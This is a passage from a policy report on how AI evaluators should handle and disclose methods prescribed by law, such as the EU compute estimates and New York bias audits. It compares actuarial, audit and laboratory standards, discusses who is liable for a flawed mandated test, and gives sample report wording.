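### What laboratories tell their customers

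Laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration, last revised in 2017. Under clause 7.1.2, a laboratory must tell a customer when it considers the requested method inappropriate or out of date. The clause makes no exception for a method requested because the law prescribes it. Laboratories therefore have a clearer duty to object to a legally prescribed method than actuaries do under section 4.2.

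The warning goes only to the customer, though. If a paint company asks for an obsolete test and the laboratory objects, the standard doesn't require the laboratory to include the objection in the test report, so a shop or parent who reads the report may never learn of it. This is the rule's main weakness as a model for published AI evaluations.

A laboratory may deviate from a method only if it documents the deviation, justifies it technically, authorises it and gets the customer's acceptance. It must also report any additions to the method, deviations from it or exclusions, unless it has a valid reason not to. Requiring the customer's acceptance protects them from surprises, but it could also let them block a better method.

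The standard also requires a laboratory that states whether a product passes or fails to have a "decision rule" for taking measurement uncertainty into account. If the uncertainty affects whether the product meets the limit, the report must include it. If a Chinese chatbot scored exactly 90%, the pass mark, the laboratory would have to report that the margin of error extends to both sides of that mark.

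However, under a note in the standard, the laboratory does not have to consider the risk of a wrong decision when a regulation prescribes the decision rule. If China's standard is read as setting a simple 90% cutoff, the laboratory would not have to consider the chance that a model slightly below it passes by luck. As with the actuaries, a legal rule reduces what the specialist must consider, even though the risk to the public is the same.

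| | Actuaries (ASOP 41) | Financial auditors (ISA 210) | Laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty when the law prescribes a poor method | Name the law and the method, and state compliance | Accept only if the accounts include extra information | Warn the customer |
| Does the reader learn of the specialist's objection? | Not under section 4.2 alone | The reader sees the extra information and a paragraph pointing to it | Not necessarily |
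| Limit on the conclusion | General duty to present the work fairly | No "true and fair" unless the law requires the phrase | Pass or fail only with a stated decision rule |
| Deviation from a professional or technical method | Explain its nature, rationale and effect | Outside these paragraphs | Justify it, get the customer's consent and record it |
| Prescribed form that could mislead | Separate letter | Extra explanation, or refusal | No special rule |
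| Who can act on a breach | Professional disciplinary bodies | Audit regulators and professional bodies | The body that accredited the laboratory |

### What AI evaluators can adopt

AI evaluators have no common licence, and no single body can discipline them all, though some belong to a regulated profession. For example, an actuary who tests an insurer's model in that capacity is bound by ASOP 41, but a computer scientist who does the same work is not.

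Evaluators can make many of the same disclosures as the three professions without a licence. Any evaluator can name the law, describe the prescribed method and take responsibility for everything else in the report. An evaluator can also drop the actuaries' exception and state disagreement with a method set by law just as it would with one chosen by a client. The simplest way to make a promise of disclosure credible is to publish it as a general policy and put it in every contract, so that a client can't negotiate it away after seeing a bad result.

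The right to refuse work is harder to copy. When an auditor turns down a bank, any other auditor the bank approaches should apply the same standard. But a New York employer whose auditor insists on publishing the 0.43 can hire one who doesn't, provided the replacement meets the city's independence rules. The refusal then protects the first auditor's reputation but doesn't help the applicants. Regulators could make refusals more effective by requiring companies to disclose when an evaluator withdraws and why. Listed companies in the United States already have to report publicly when their financial auditor resigns.

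Accreditation may be the easiest of the three systems to extend to AI, because it applies to an organisation and covers many kinds of test. An accreditation body checks, among other things, whether a laboratory gets the right answer on samples with known properties, such as paint with a known amount of lead. It could test bias auditors similarly, by sending them all the same invented set of applicants and comparing the impact ratios they calculate. This would have exposed the New York auditors who reported ratios above 1. The body could also check compute estimates this way, using an invented training run.

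It would work less well for tests of dangerous abilities, since nobody has a model whose true ability to carry out a cyberattack is known in advance. An accreditation body could plant a known weakness in a small model and see which evaluators find it, but those evaluators may still miss abilities that emerge in a much larger model. For these tests, accreditation could show that an evaluator keeps good records and reports its deviations, but readers would still need other evidence that the test measures the danger.

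## Who is responsible for the effects of a mandated method

The party that chooses a method, the party that must apply it correctly and the party that pays if it causes harm can all be different. In the New York audit with impact ratios of 0.92 and 0.43, the city's Department chose the median as the cutoff, and the auditor had to calculate the 0.92 ratio correctly. A woman who lost an interview because of her sex would normally sue the employer, who neither chose the cutoff nor calculated the ratio.

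| | Responsibility for choosing the method | Responsibility for applying it correctly | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Everything the rule fixes | Must enforce the rule correctly | Rarely pays, because courts seldom award damages for a poor rule |
| Provider or employer | Every choice the rule leaves open, unless it delegates the choice | Keeps the legal duty even if it hires someone to do the work | Usually pays first, in fines or damages |
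| Evaluator | The choices its client leaves to it | Owes the client competent work | May have to compensate the client for careless work, and outsiders only in some cases |
| Auditor | How to check the claim, unless the law prescribes this | Owes the client competent and independent work | As for evaluators, and may also lose a registration or accreditation |

### Duties in the EU and New York

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, including its duty to notify, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that made a careful estimate should therefore not face a fine merely because the estimate later proved wrong. The provider remains responsible for anything its lawyers send in response to a formal request for information.

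A provider that wrongly fails to notify the European Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk. The provider's duties then date from the moment the model met the threshold, which may be months before the designation. If the Commission has accepted a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, it can reverse that decision after learning that the provider gave misleading information. Article 101 contains no fines for outside evaluators.

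New York City makes employers responsible for the yearly audit, so an employer may have to pay a fine for the auditor's mistake. Vendors often supply an audit with their software, but DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that such an audit meets the law's requirements.

### Audits in Illinois and California

The annual audit is the Illinois law's most significant departure from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the law's requirements for risk frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

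The Illinois General Assembly did not prescribe an audit method, but auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and describe their methodology in the report. They must also describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, explain the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

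The developer writes its own framework, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed it. If the framework gives a model one attempt at each dangerous task, the auditor can confirm that the model had one attempt and report full compliance, although ten attempts might have given a very different result. The law doesn't stop the auditor from criticising that choice, but it doesn't clearly require the auditor to do so.

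A separate rule partly fills that gap by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A developer that advertised the single-attempt result as proof of safety, knowing that more attempts had succeeded, could break this rule even though the result was correct. In the Illinois General Assembly's version of the bill before final passage, a large developer that makes such a statement or fails to have the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. These penalties apply to the developer, not to its auditor.

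California passed two laws about outside assessment in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary system that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Once designated, they must send the state a summary of their methods every year.

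An earlier draft would have given the choice of method to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a commission that would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The legislature dropped the commission, so responsibility for the method moved largely to the assessors. They can abandon a faulty test more easily as a result, but two assessors may examine the same model with different methods and reach results that readers can't compare.

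California's other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before they offer or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy or validity of their methods. They must also report the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence and anything in scope that they did not assess. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. Qualified accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on reports and independence.

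| Law | Who must obtain an outside assessment | Does the law set the method? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Signatories of the code whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | No, beyond general quality requirements |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers, every year | Yes, including the formula |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No, it refers to accepted auditing standards and best practices |
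| California, SB 813 | Nobody | No, assessors propose their own methods |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | No, it refers to "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist |

California's legislature has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring companies to hire them. In July 2026, the committee noted that the state had not yet passed any law requiring independent AI audits, and neither of the new laws requires them.

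### How far compliance protects a company

A company that used the prescribed method may still have to compensate someone its product has harmed. In the EU, the main defence is in the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect.

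This defence is narrower than it may appear. Suppose a future law requires AI tools that tell callers how urgently they need a doctor to pass an official test of 200 written cases, with a pass mark of 95%. In 10 cases, the official answer wrongly tells people with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning. One tool gives the official answer in 192 cases (96%) and passes. Those 192 include the 10 wrong answers, so its advice is medically correct in only 182 cases (91%).

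If a caller follows the bad advice and dies, the provider can't use the defence merely because the tool passed the test. If the tool would have given the same advice anyway, it was already defective before the test, which only failed to detect the defect. The provider would have a better argument if it had trained the tool to match the official answers. A tool that answered those 10 cases correctly would be marked wrong on all of them and would need a perfect score on the other 190 to reach 95%, so the law would have made a safe tool almost impossible to sell. Even then, a court might ask why the provider sold the tool without warning its users.

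Mandated tests usually measure products without changing them, so this defence will rarely help a provider that relied on a poor test. Following the European Commission's compute guidelines wouldn't help either, because they don't bind providers and, as the Commission states, don't apply to EU liability law. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a rejected job applicant could not use it to claim for discrimination.

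American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of due care, but not as proof, so they may still find a company negligent if a reasonable company would have taken further precautions. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises this rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Its commentary on defective products gives compliance more weight when the regulation is recent, addresses the exact problem in the case, and was developed through a thorough, expert process. Compliance therefore protects a company less when the mandated method is outdated. However, federal law blocks some state-law claims altogether, such as those over certain medical devices that federal regulators have approved.

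SB 813 applies a similar rule to AI audits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. It may be hard to tell which standards qualify, because the final text no longer includes the commission that would have published them and only requires the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it sets its criteria for auditors.

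Illinois and New York expressly bar private individuals from suing over breaches of their frontier AI laws, while California's SB 53 has no express bar, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The Illinois bill preserves people's rights under other laws, so a victim could still sue an Illinois developer for ordinary negligence, and the developer could not end the case by producing a favourable audit.

### When the certifier is liable

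The EU Court of Justice considered the liability of bodies that certify products in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15, 2017). Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants in Germany that the French manufacturer PIP had filled with industrial silicone. She had them removed and claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had assessed PIP's quality system under EU law. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory several times, always with advance notice, but it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

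The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the legal requirements, it had to take every step needed to fulfil its duties. It also held that certification was meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a certifier must compensate them. The German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women with PIP implants, so the outcome can depend on the country and the evidence.

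*Schmitt* concerned medical device rules that the EU has since replaced with stricter ones. Its reasoning is most relevant to the bodies that certify some high-risk systems under the AI Act. These bodies must generally carry liability insurance. Outside evaluators of general-purpose models have no official certifying role, but a national court might still apply similar reasoning to one that ignored clear signs of danger.

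A certifier can also become liable by encouraging the public to trust its judgement. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court allowed a shopper who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. She could sue even though she had no contract with the publisher. An evaluator that lets a provider use the evaluator's name in an advertisement may take a similar risk.

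### An evaluator says nothing about a defective test

If the evaluator of the medical tool notices the 10 wrong answers but reports the 96% without comment, it is responsible for hiding what it knew, even though the regulator chose the test and the evaluator applied it correctly. *Schmitt* supports this by analogy, because the evaluator had evidence of danger. So does the American actuaries' rule that an actuary who does not say who chose a method is responsible for it. In California, an auditor that left such a limitation out of an audit covered by AB 1405 could lose its registration.

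The dead caller's family would probably sue the provider, which sold the tool. The provider might then be able to recover part of any damages it paid from the evaluator, depending on their contract and national law.

The evaluator is responsible for not reporting the error, even if its client hired it only to run the official test, because it knew of a definite error and could have described it in one sentence. If nobody else had reported the error, the evaluator's silence also kept the regulator from correcting the test. There is good reason not to hold an evaluator responsible for flaws that it merely suspected or could easily have missed. The regulator can consult more doctors than the evaluator can, and evaluators who were liable for every doubtful question might fill their reports with warnings that nobody reads.

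### A provider picks the favourable method

For the hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters, the architecture shortcut gave 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware formula gave 1.1 × 10²⁵. Suppose the provider acts on the lower estimate only because it avoids notification. The Commission is responsible for allowing both methods, and the provider for choosing between them. If the Commission later establishes that the true total was above 10²⁵, the provider's written reasons will probably matter most in deciding whether the provider was negligent. A consultant who calculated both estimates is responsible for the calculations and for telling the provider that the results differ, but not for the provider's decision.

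The provider could defend its choice by comparing it to tax planning. Taxpayers may generally choose the lawful option that costs them least, and legislators who dislike the result can change the law. The Commission could likewise have told providers to act on the higher estimate. Punishing a company for making a choice it was offered seems unfair.

The tax comparison works better for rules that deliberately offer different outcomes. The two compute methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, so a provider that thinks 1.1 × 10²⁵ is more accurate can't honestly treat 9.6 × 10²⁴ as its best estimate, even though the figures are close. The comparison is much stronger for a provider that fixed its method in advance and had no reason to doubt the result.

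A provider might be fined for failing to notify and still owe nothing to the victim of a cyberattack that used its model. To get compensation, the victim might have to show that notification would have led to an evaluation, that the evaluation would have found the danger, and that the provider would then have prevented the attack, and each of these steps is uncertain.

### An evaluator breaks the rule with a better test

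Another medical tool gives correct advice in all 10 cases where the official answer is wrong, and in 187 of the other 190. Its official score is 187 out of 200, or 93.5%, so it fails. With the answers corrected, it scores 197, or 98.5%. The evaluator submits only the corrected score, and the provider starts selling the tool.

The evaluator is responsible for the deviation, and the provider is responsible for selling a tool without the required pass. If the evaluator had concealed the change, the provider might recover its losses from the evaluator. The breach could also weaken the provider's position in a later lawsuit. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it fails mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The provider can rebut this presumption, and the corrected score would be useful evidence.

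There is a strong argument for blaming the regulator instead. A tool that tells people having heart attacks to wait passed the regulator's test, and one that sends them to hospital failed. Punishing the evaluator would encourage other evaluators to follow the official answers even when they know people could die.

But an evaluator can be wrong about which test is better, and a regulator that sees only the new score can't check. The evaluator could have submitted both scores and listed the 10 errors. It also didn't need to break the rule to protect itself from a negligence claim, at least in the United States, because under the *Restatement* nobody is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have required breaking a statute. The regulator should still take its own mistake into account when it sets a penalty, and charge little or nothing if the evaluator openly explained the change. The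 regulator is also responsible for the time the safer tool spends off the market.

### A regulator leaves a reported defect in place

Suppose the evaluator reports the 10 wrong answers, the regulator acknowledges the report, and the test is unchanged a year later. The regulator has had time to correct the answers, and only it can do so. It therefore has the greatest responsibility for harm that a corrected test would have prevented.

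An agency that keeps a defective method in place would probably not have to pay damages. The US government is generally immune from claims about its officials' policy choices. In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), however, the Supreme Court allowed a family's claim over a polio vaccine to proceed, because the family alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the regulations required. An agency is thus easier to sue for breaking its own binding rules than for keeping a bad rule. In the EU, the European Commission has to pay damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives people rights, and leaving guidelines unrevised would rarely qualify. The Commission has promised to review its compute guidelines, but the promise includes no procedure for answering someone who reports a defect.

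Public auditors can hold a regulator to account without a lawsuit, as the New York State Comptroller did over the city's bias audits. The Comptroller found violations that the Department had missed. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller also found the Department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But the Comptroller was examining enforcement, and a similar review might not cover whether the prescribed formula was sound.

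The best argument for holding the provider responsible instead is that it can act faster. It can warn callers on the day it learns of the error, while the regulator may have to hold a consultation first. The provider also earns money from the tool. If regulators had to pay, taxpayers would bear the cost, and officials might become reluctant to prescribe any test. These are good reasons to make the provider compensate the victim, but they do not justify making the provider of the safer tool bear its own losses, since that provider has done nothing wrong and cannot correct the official answers.

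A regulator could reduce these problems with little effort by publishing each reported defect, along with its decision and reasons, within a fixed period such as 90 days. Other evaluators could then mention the defect in their reports, and a provider could no longer claim it had no way of knowing about it.

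## Writing the report on an AI system

An evaluator who has to use a flawed method can avoid most of the blame for its flaws by describing them to the reader. A phrase such as "prepared in accordance with applicable law" isn't enough, because a job applicant can't tell from it that an impact ratio depends on the median score.

### What the report should contain

Seven items are enough for most reports. Professional rules already require several of them, but bind only members of the profession. In the table, "inference" marks anything that existing rules don't require and that is included only because readers need to know it.

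| Item | Reason | Existing rule or inference |
|---|---|---|
| The provision and its version | Rules change, and people may read the report years later | Actuaries must name the law; giving the version is an inference |
| What the provision prescribed | Readers can tell the law's choices from the evaluator's | Required of actuaries |
| Who made each choice it left open, and when | These choices can change the result, and the client may have made them | Actuaries must name the party responsible for important methods; the timing is an inference |
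| Whether the evaluator followed the method | Readers could mistake a substitute for the mandated result | Required of actuaries and, for deviations, of accredited laboratories |
| How the method departs from best practice, in which direction and by how much | A correct figure can still mislead | Inference; actuaries generally have to do something similar only for methods that someone other than the law chose |
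| Any supplementary result | It shows what difference the departure makes | Inference for AI; required of actuaries in many pension valuations |
| Uses that the result does not support | Readers may take a narrow figure as a general verdict | Required of actuaries; from 2029, some AI auditors in California must report an audit's limitations |

These items are in addition to the usual contents of an evaluation report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists the minimum as the purpose, the method, the exact model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflict of interest. A good test for the amount of detail is the Actuarial Standards Board's requirement that an actuary's report be clear enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work was reasonable.

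The version of a rule matters because people often use a figure after the rule has changed. The European Commission is reviewing its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so someone who reads a 2026 compute estimate in 2029 may compare it with a different threshold. Actuaries have to give the date up to which they considered data. If a later report by the same actuary reaches a materially different result, it must make clear that the earlier result is no longer valid and explain the change. New York's bias audits need a similar rule, because some employers post each new audit at the old one's web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their dataset because it disappeared from its website before they could verify their data.

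Gerchick and colleagues mention a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor tries different data or models and presents the most favourable outcome. A reader can't detect this from the final figure, so the report should state whether the auditor made each choice left open before or after seeing results. Sometimes an evaluator has good reason to change a test partway through, for example because the model misunderstood the instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

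The evaluator should give the size of a departure if possible. "The estimate leaves out 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% of the reported total" is much more useful than "the estimate may not include all relevant computation". An evaluator who can't calculate the size should give the direction if it is clear, and otherwise explain why it is unknown. For instance, a New York auditor without interview records can explain that the median ratio may be higher or lower than the ratio among the applicants the employer interviewed.

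The same part of the report should also give the sampling error if the mandated method doesn't account for it. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. So another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

### What AI reporting standards cover

Several documents now describe how to report an AI evaluation. A provider that signs the EU code of practice must send the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for published results, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The current version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard called AEF-1, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the forum's creation as a positive development. In January 2026, the US standards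 agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff.

| Document | What it covers about method | Does it cover a method imposed by law? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | How the provider ran and scored its tests and elicited the model, with sample inputs and outputs | No, and the code itself names no test |
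| STREAM | Test items, grading, elicitation, uncertainty, comparison with people, and interpretation | No question in its checklist concerns one |
| AEF-1 | The conditions in which outside evaluators work, such as their independence and access | No, its subject is the evaluator's position |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Statistical analysis, sharing of details, and qualified claims | NIST's announcement mentions none |

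These documents mostly assume that evaluators choose their own tests. In the International Network's guidance, for example, evaluators start with the purpose of the evaluation and then choose a benchmark that suits it. When a statute prescribes the test, they have to start with the test and work out what purpose it can serve.

STREAM comes closest to covering what a report on a mandated result should include. Its checklist has items for results under alternative test conditions, where a supplementary result would fit, and for any notable disagreements about what the results mean. It also has an item for the threat to which a test is relevant. If the evaluator ran a test only because the law required it, they may have to report that it is relevant to none. But McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess reporting, not the underlying tests, so a clear account of a useless test could get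 full marks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the checklist to compare three developers' reports from spring 2025.

McCaslin and colleagues also give an example of why a report should describe deviations. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included results on ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory procedures. OpenAI had replaced the benchmark's multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who compared the score with another company's ProtocolQA score would be comparing two different tests. If a law had required the original benchmark, OpenAI's version would have been both a deviation and an improvement, and readers would need to know both.

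Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to qualify claims but argues that it pays too little attention to reliability. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, and they want reports to show how much results vary between runs. This variation would be a good supplementary result for China's safety test, which requires at least 90% of answers to be acceptable. One model might always fail the same 100 of 1,000 questions, while another has a 10% chance of failing each question on any run. Both would score about 90% in a single run. Over five runs, the first would give at least one unsafe answer to 10% of the questions, and the second to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

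For now, evaluators can use one of these documents for the ordinary contents of a report and add the legal items themselves. In July 2026, NIST also published a first draft of templates for public documents about AI, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026). A field naming the law that prescribed a method would fit well in such templates.

### A statement about compute

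The provider of the hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters might publish this:

> Independent experts have confirmed that our model used only 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, safely below the EU's limit for high-risk models.

The number is correct, but most of the wording is misleading. "Used" suggests all the computation behind the model, but the figure excludes the generation of public synthetic data. "Confirmed" omits the permitted error, and "safely" poorly describes a margin of 4%. A provider may exceed the threshold and take on the extra duties, so the threshold isn't a limit. In the AI Act, "high-risk" is a different category that includes systems for tasks such as recruitment.

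A better statement would be:

> The evaluator estimates the model's cumulative training compute at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025. The provider chose this formula before training. The guidelines accept an error of 30%, which gives a range of 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes systemic risk. The estimate leaves out the roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP used to generate 2 trillion tokens of public synthetic data, as the guidelines permit. Including it would raise the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate does not show how capable or safe the model is.

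The last total has three significant figures because rounding it to 1.0 × 10²⁵ would hide the fact that it is above the threshold.

Readers could still mistake the 30% for the evaluator's own uncertainty, when it is only the error that the Commission tolerates. This evaluator knows the number of parameters and tokens exactly, so the main error comes from attention, which the formula leaves out. If the training texts were 2,000 tokens long, attention would add only about 1%, and reporting that figure would be more informative than giving the official margin. If they were 8,000 tokens long, attention would take the model over the threshold even without the synthetic data, so the statement would have to include attention.

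### A statement about bias

A vendor might advertise the result of a New York audit like this:

> Our hiring tool passed its independent New York City bias audit, with a perfect score of 1.00 for women.

New York sets no pass mark, so the tool can't have passed. The employer interviewed 15% of the men and 5% of the women, so "perfect" also wrongly suggests that women did as well as men in the hiring process.

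Some readers will already expect too much of the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that news outlets described the law as requiring companies to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". An unexplained 1.00 would seem to these readers to be that proof.

A better statement would be:

> New York City's 2023 rule on bias audits requires the auditor to compare how often men and women score above the median. In 2025, 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and half of each group scored above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1.00. The employer interviews only the 200 applicants with the highest scores, who included 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.45). The rule permits this second ratio but does not require it. The auditor took the cutoff from the employer's interview records before calculating either ratio. The law sets no pass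 mark. The ratios do not show why men and women scored differently, or how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

Calculating the interval means treating the 2,000 applicants as a sample of the people who might apply for similar jobs. The interval is well below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

Many people will see only one sentence of the report, in a headline or a search result, so the auditor should write one that states both findings, such as "Men and women were equally likely to score in the top half, but men were three times as likely to get an interview." Both ratios should also appear in the same table. An employer that puts the 1.00 on its careers page and the 0.33 on page 14 of a linked document has disclosed both, but few applicants will find the interview ratio, which is the one that matters to them.

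### Forms, secrets and hazardous details

An official form may have a box for the result and no room for an explanation. Actuaries deal with this by attaching a cover letter, but the letter is easily separated from the form. An AI evaluator can reduce that risk by publishing the letter at a permanent web address and entering the address in any box that accepts text. The Actuarial Standards Board also allows actuaries to include a condition that others may pass on a document only in full. A client who respects the condition wouldn't circulate the result alone, but a journalist could still quote it. New York's bias audits don't have this problem, because the published summary has room for an explanation.

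Confidentiality is particularly difficult when reporting compute, because outsiders can run the formulas backwards. The improved statement gives 8 × 10²³ FLOP for generating 2 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a competitor can divide 8 × 10²³ by twice the number of tokens, or 4 trillion, and learn that the model has 200 billion parameters. Dividing the training compute of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by six times the parameter count then gives the 8 trillion training tokens. Deleting the number of synthetic tokens from the statement wouldn't help, because the synthetic data are public and anyone can count the tokens.

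A provider that wants to keep these numbers secret could publish a rougher statement, for example that the excluded work took less than 10²⁴ FLOP but would bring the total above 10²⁵. A competitor could then work out only that the model has between 100 and 250 billion parameters. Readers would still learn the most important fact, that the exclusion keeps the total from exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can keep the exact figures in its technical documentation for the AI Office.

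The contract should state who decides what is confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer and have deep access, recommends an agreement on access, information handling, independence and legal protection. It warns that an assessment may lose its independence or credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. A reasonable compromise is to give the developer a fixed period, such as ten days, to mark trade secrets in the draft, but no right to change the findings. The published version should show where the developer removed information and what kind of information it was.

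Some secret details would also be dangerous to publish. An evaluator may find that a prescribed test of biological knowledge omits an important route to a weapon, and describing that gap would point people to the route. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report and giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, whose statement appears in the report. ISED suggests describing how the evaluator made and validated the test questions, possibly with harmless invented examples. It also advises evaluators to hold back a large share of their questions so that developers can't train future models on them.

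A third party's statement can easily be too vague to be useful. For example, "The institute has reviewed the evaluation" would be true even if an official had only read it. For a mandated test, the statement should specify what the institute checked and whether it agrees that the test understates the danger.

### Clients and lawsuits

A client may refuse to publish a supplementary result after seeing it. The blog post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes an arrangement for AI benchmarks that would prevent this. An outside auditor would test the model with both the company's preferred tools and a standard setup, report both scores, and commit to publishing them at the model's launch. The author would like these auditors to be non-profits that do not depend on a single funder.

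Employers in New York have to publish only a summary of the audit, so the auditor's contract should cover the wording of that summary. If the contract lets the auditor put the 0.33 in the full report but gives the employer control of the summary, the employer can learn of the problem and still show applicants only the 1.00.

If a client won't agree to a second figure in advance, the auditor can still describe the departure in words: "The employer interviews about one applicant in ten. The required ratio does not compare men and women at that cutoff, and the employer did not ask for one that does." This is weaker than a number, but it gives an applicant or a journalist a question to ask the employer. The auditor must not use this wording after calculating the second figure, 0.33, because it would suggest that nobody knows the answer.

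Clients often refuse to publish their figures because they fear being sued, and they have some reason to. A rejected woman could use a published 0.33 as evidence of discrimination she might otherwise never have suspected. A company that publishes such a figure takes that risk for its applicants' benefit.

But keeping quiet still carries legal risk. The Actuarial Standards Board reminds actuaries that any recorded communication, including emails and spreadsheets, may have to be produced in legal proceedings. An employer that received the 0.33 ratio and left it out of the summary may have to explain both the gap and the omission in court. Even if the auditor never calculated the ratio, the applicant's expert could calculate it from the employer's records.

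To limit the risk, an auditor should report that the ratio is 0.33 and leave the question of unlawful discrimination to a court, since the employer may have a lawful reason for the difference. The report can also record what the employer did next. An employer that found the gap in March and stopped using the scores in April is in a better position than one that found it and did nothing. The evaluator may need protection too, for example from a developer that threatens to sue over an unwelcome finding. A safe-harbour clause in the contract can protect the evaluator, but it can't protect the client from claims by applicants.

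### Disclaimers that nobody reads

While the Actuarial Standards Board was revising its rules, one commentator objected that reports would become so "laden down by disclosures" that it would be hard to communicate clearly. The board replied that actuaries could put the disclosures in a separate section. A separate section keeps the findings readable but makes the disclosures easier to skip.

Disclosures that could change the legal outcome or the reader's conclusion belong beside the result, and the rest can go in an annex. In the compute statement, the exclusion of public synthetic data would stay beside the result because including the data takes the total over the threshold. If the total were 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same exclusion could go in the annex.

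An evaluator can spot an empty disclaimer by asking whether it could appear unchanged in a report on a different system. For example, "Impact ratios may not reflect all aspects of the hiring process" could appear in every bias audit in New York, and readers soon learn to ignore such sentences. A specific finding such as "Men were three times as likely to get an interview" is more informative because it applies only to systems for which it is true.

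Templates can make this problem worse if they supply the sentences as well as the headings. ISED expects evaluators to use templates more often but warns that rigid ones may encourage gaming. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists their flexibility as an open question. For mandated methods, a template could fix the seven items and require a number, a direction or a reason under "departure from best practice", while leaving the wording to the evaluator. An evaluator who found no departure would have to write and sign a statement saying so, which is harder to do carelessly than leaving a standard disclaimer in place.
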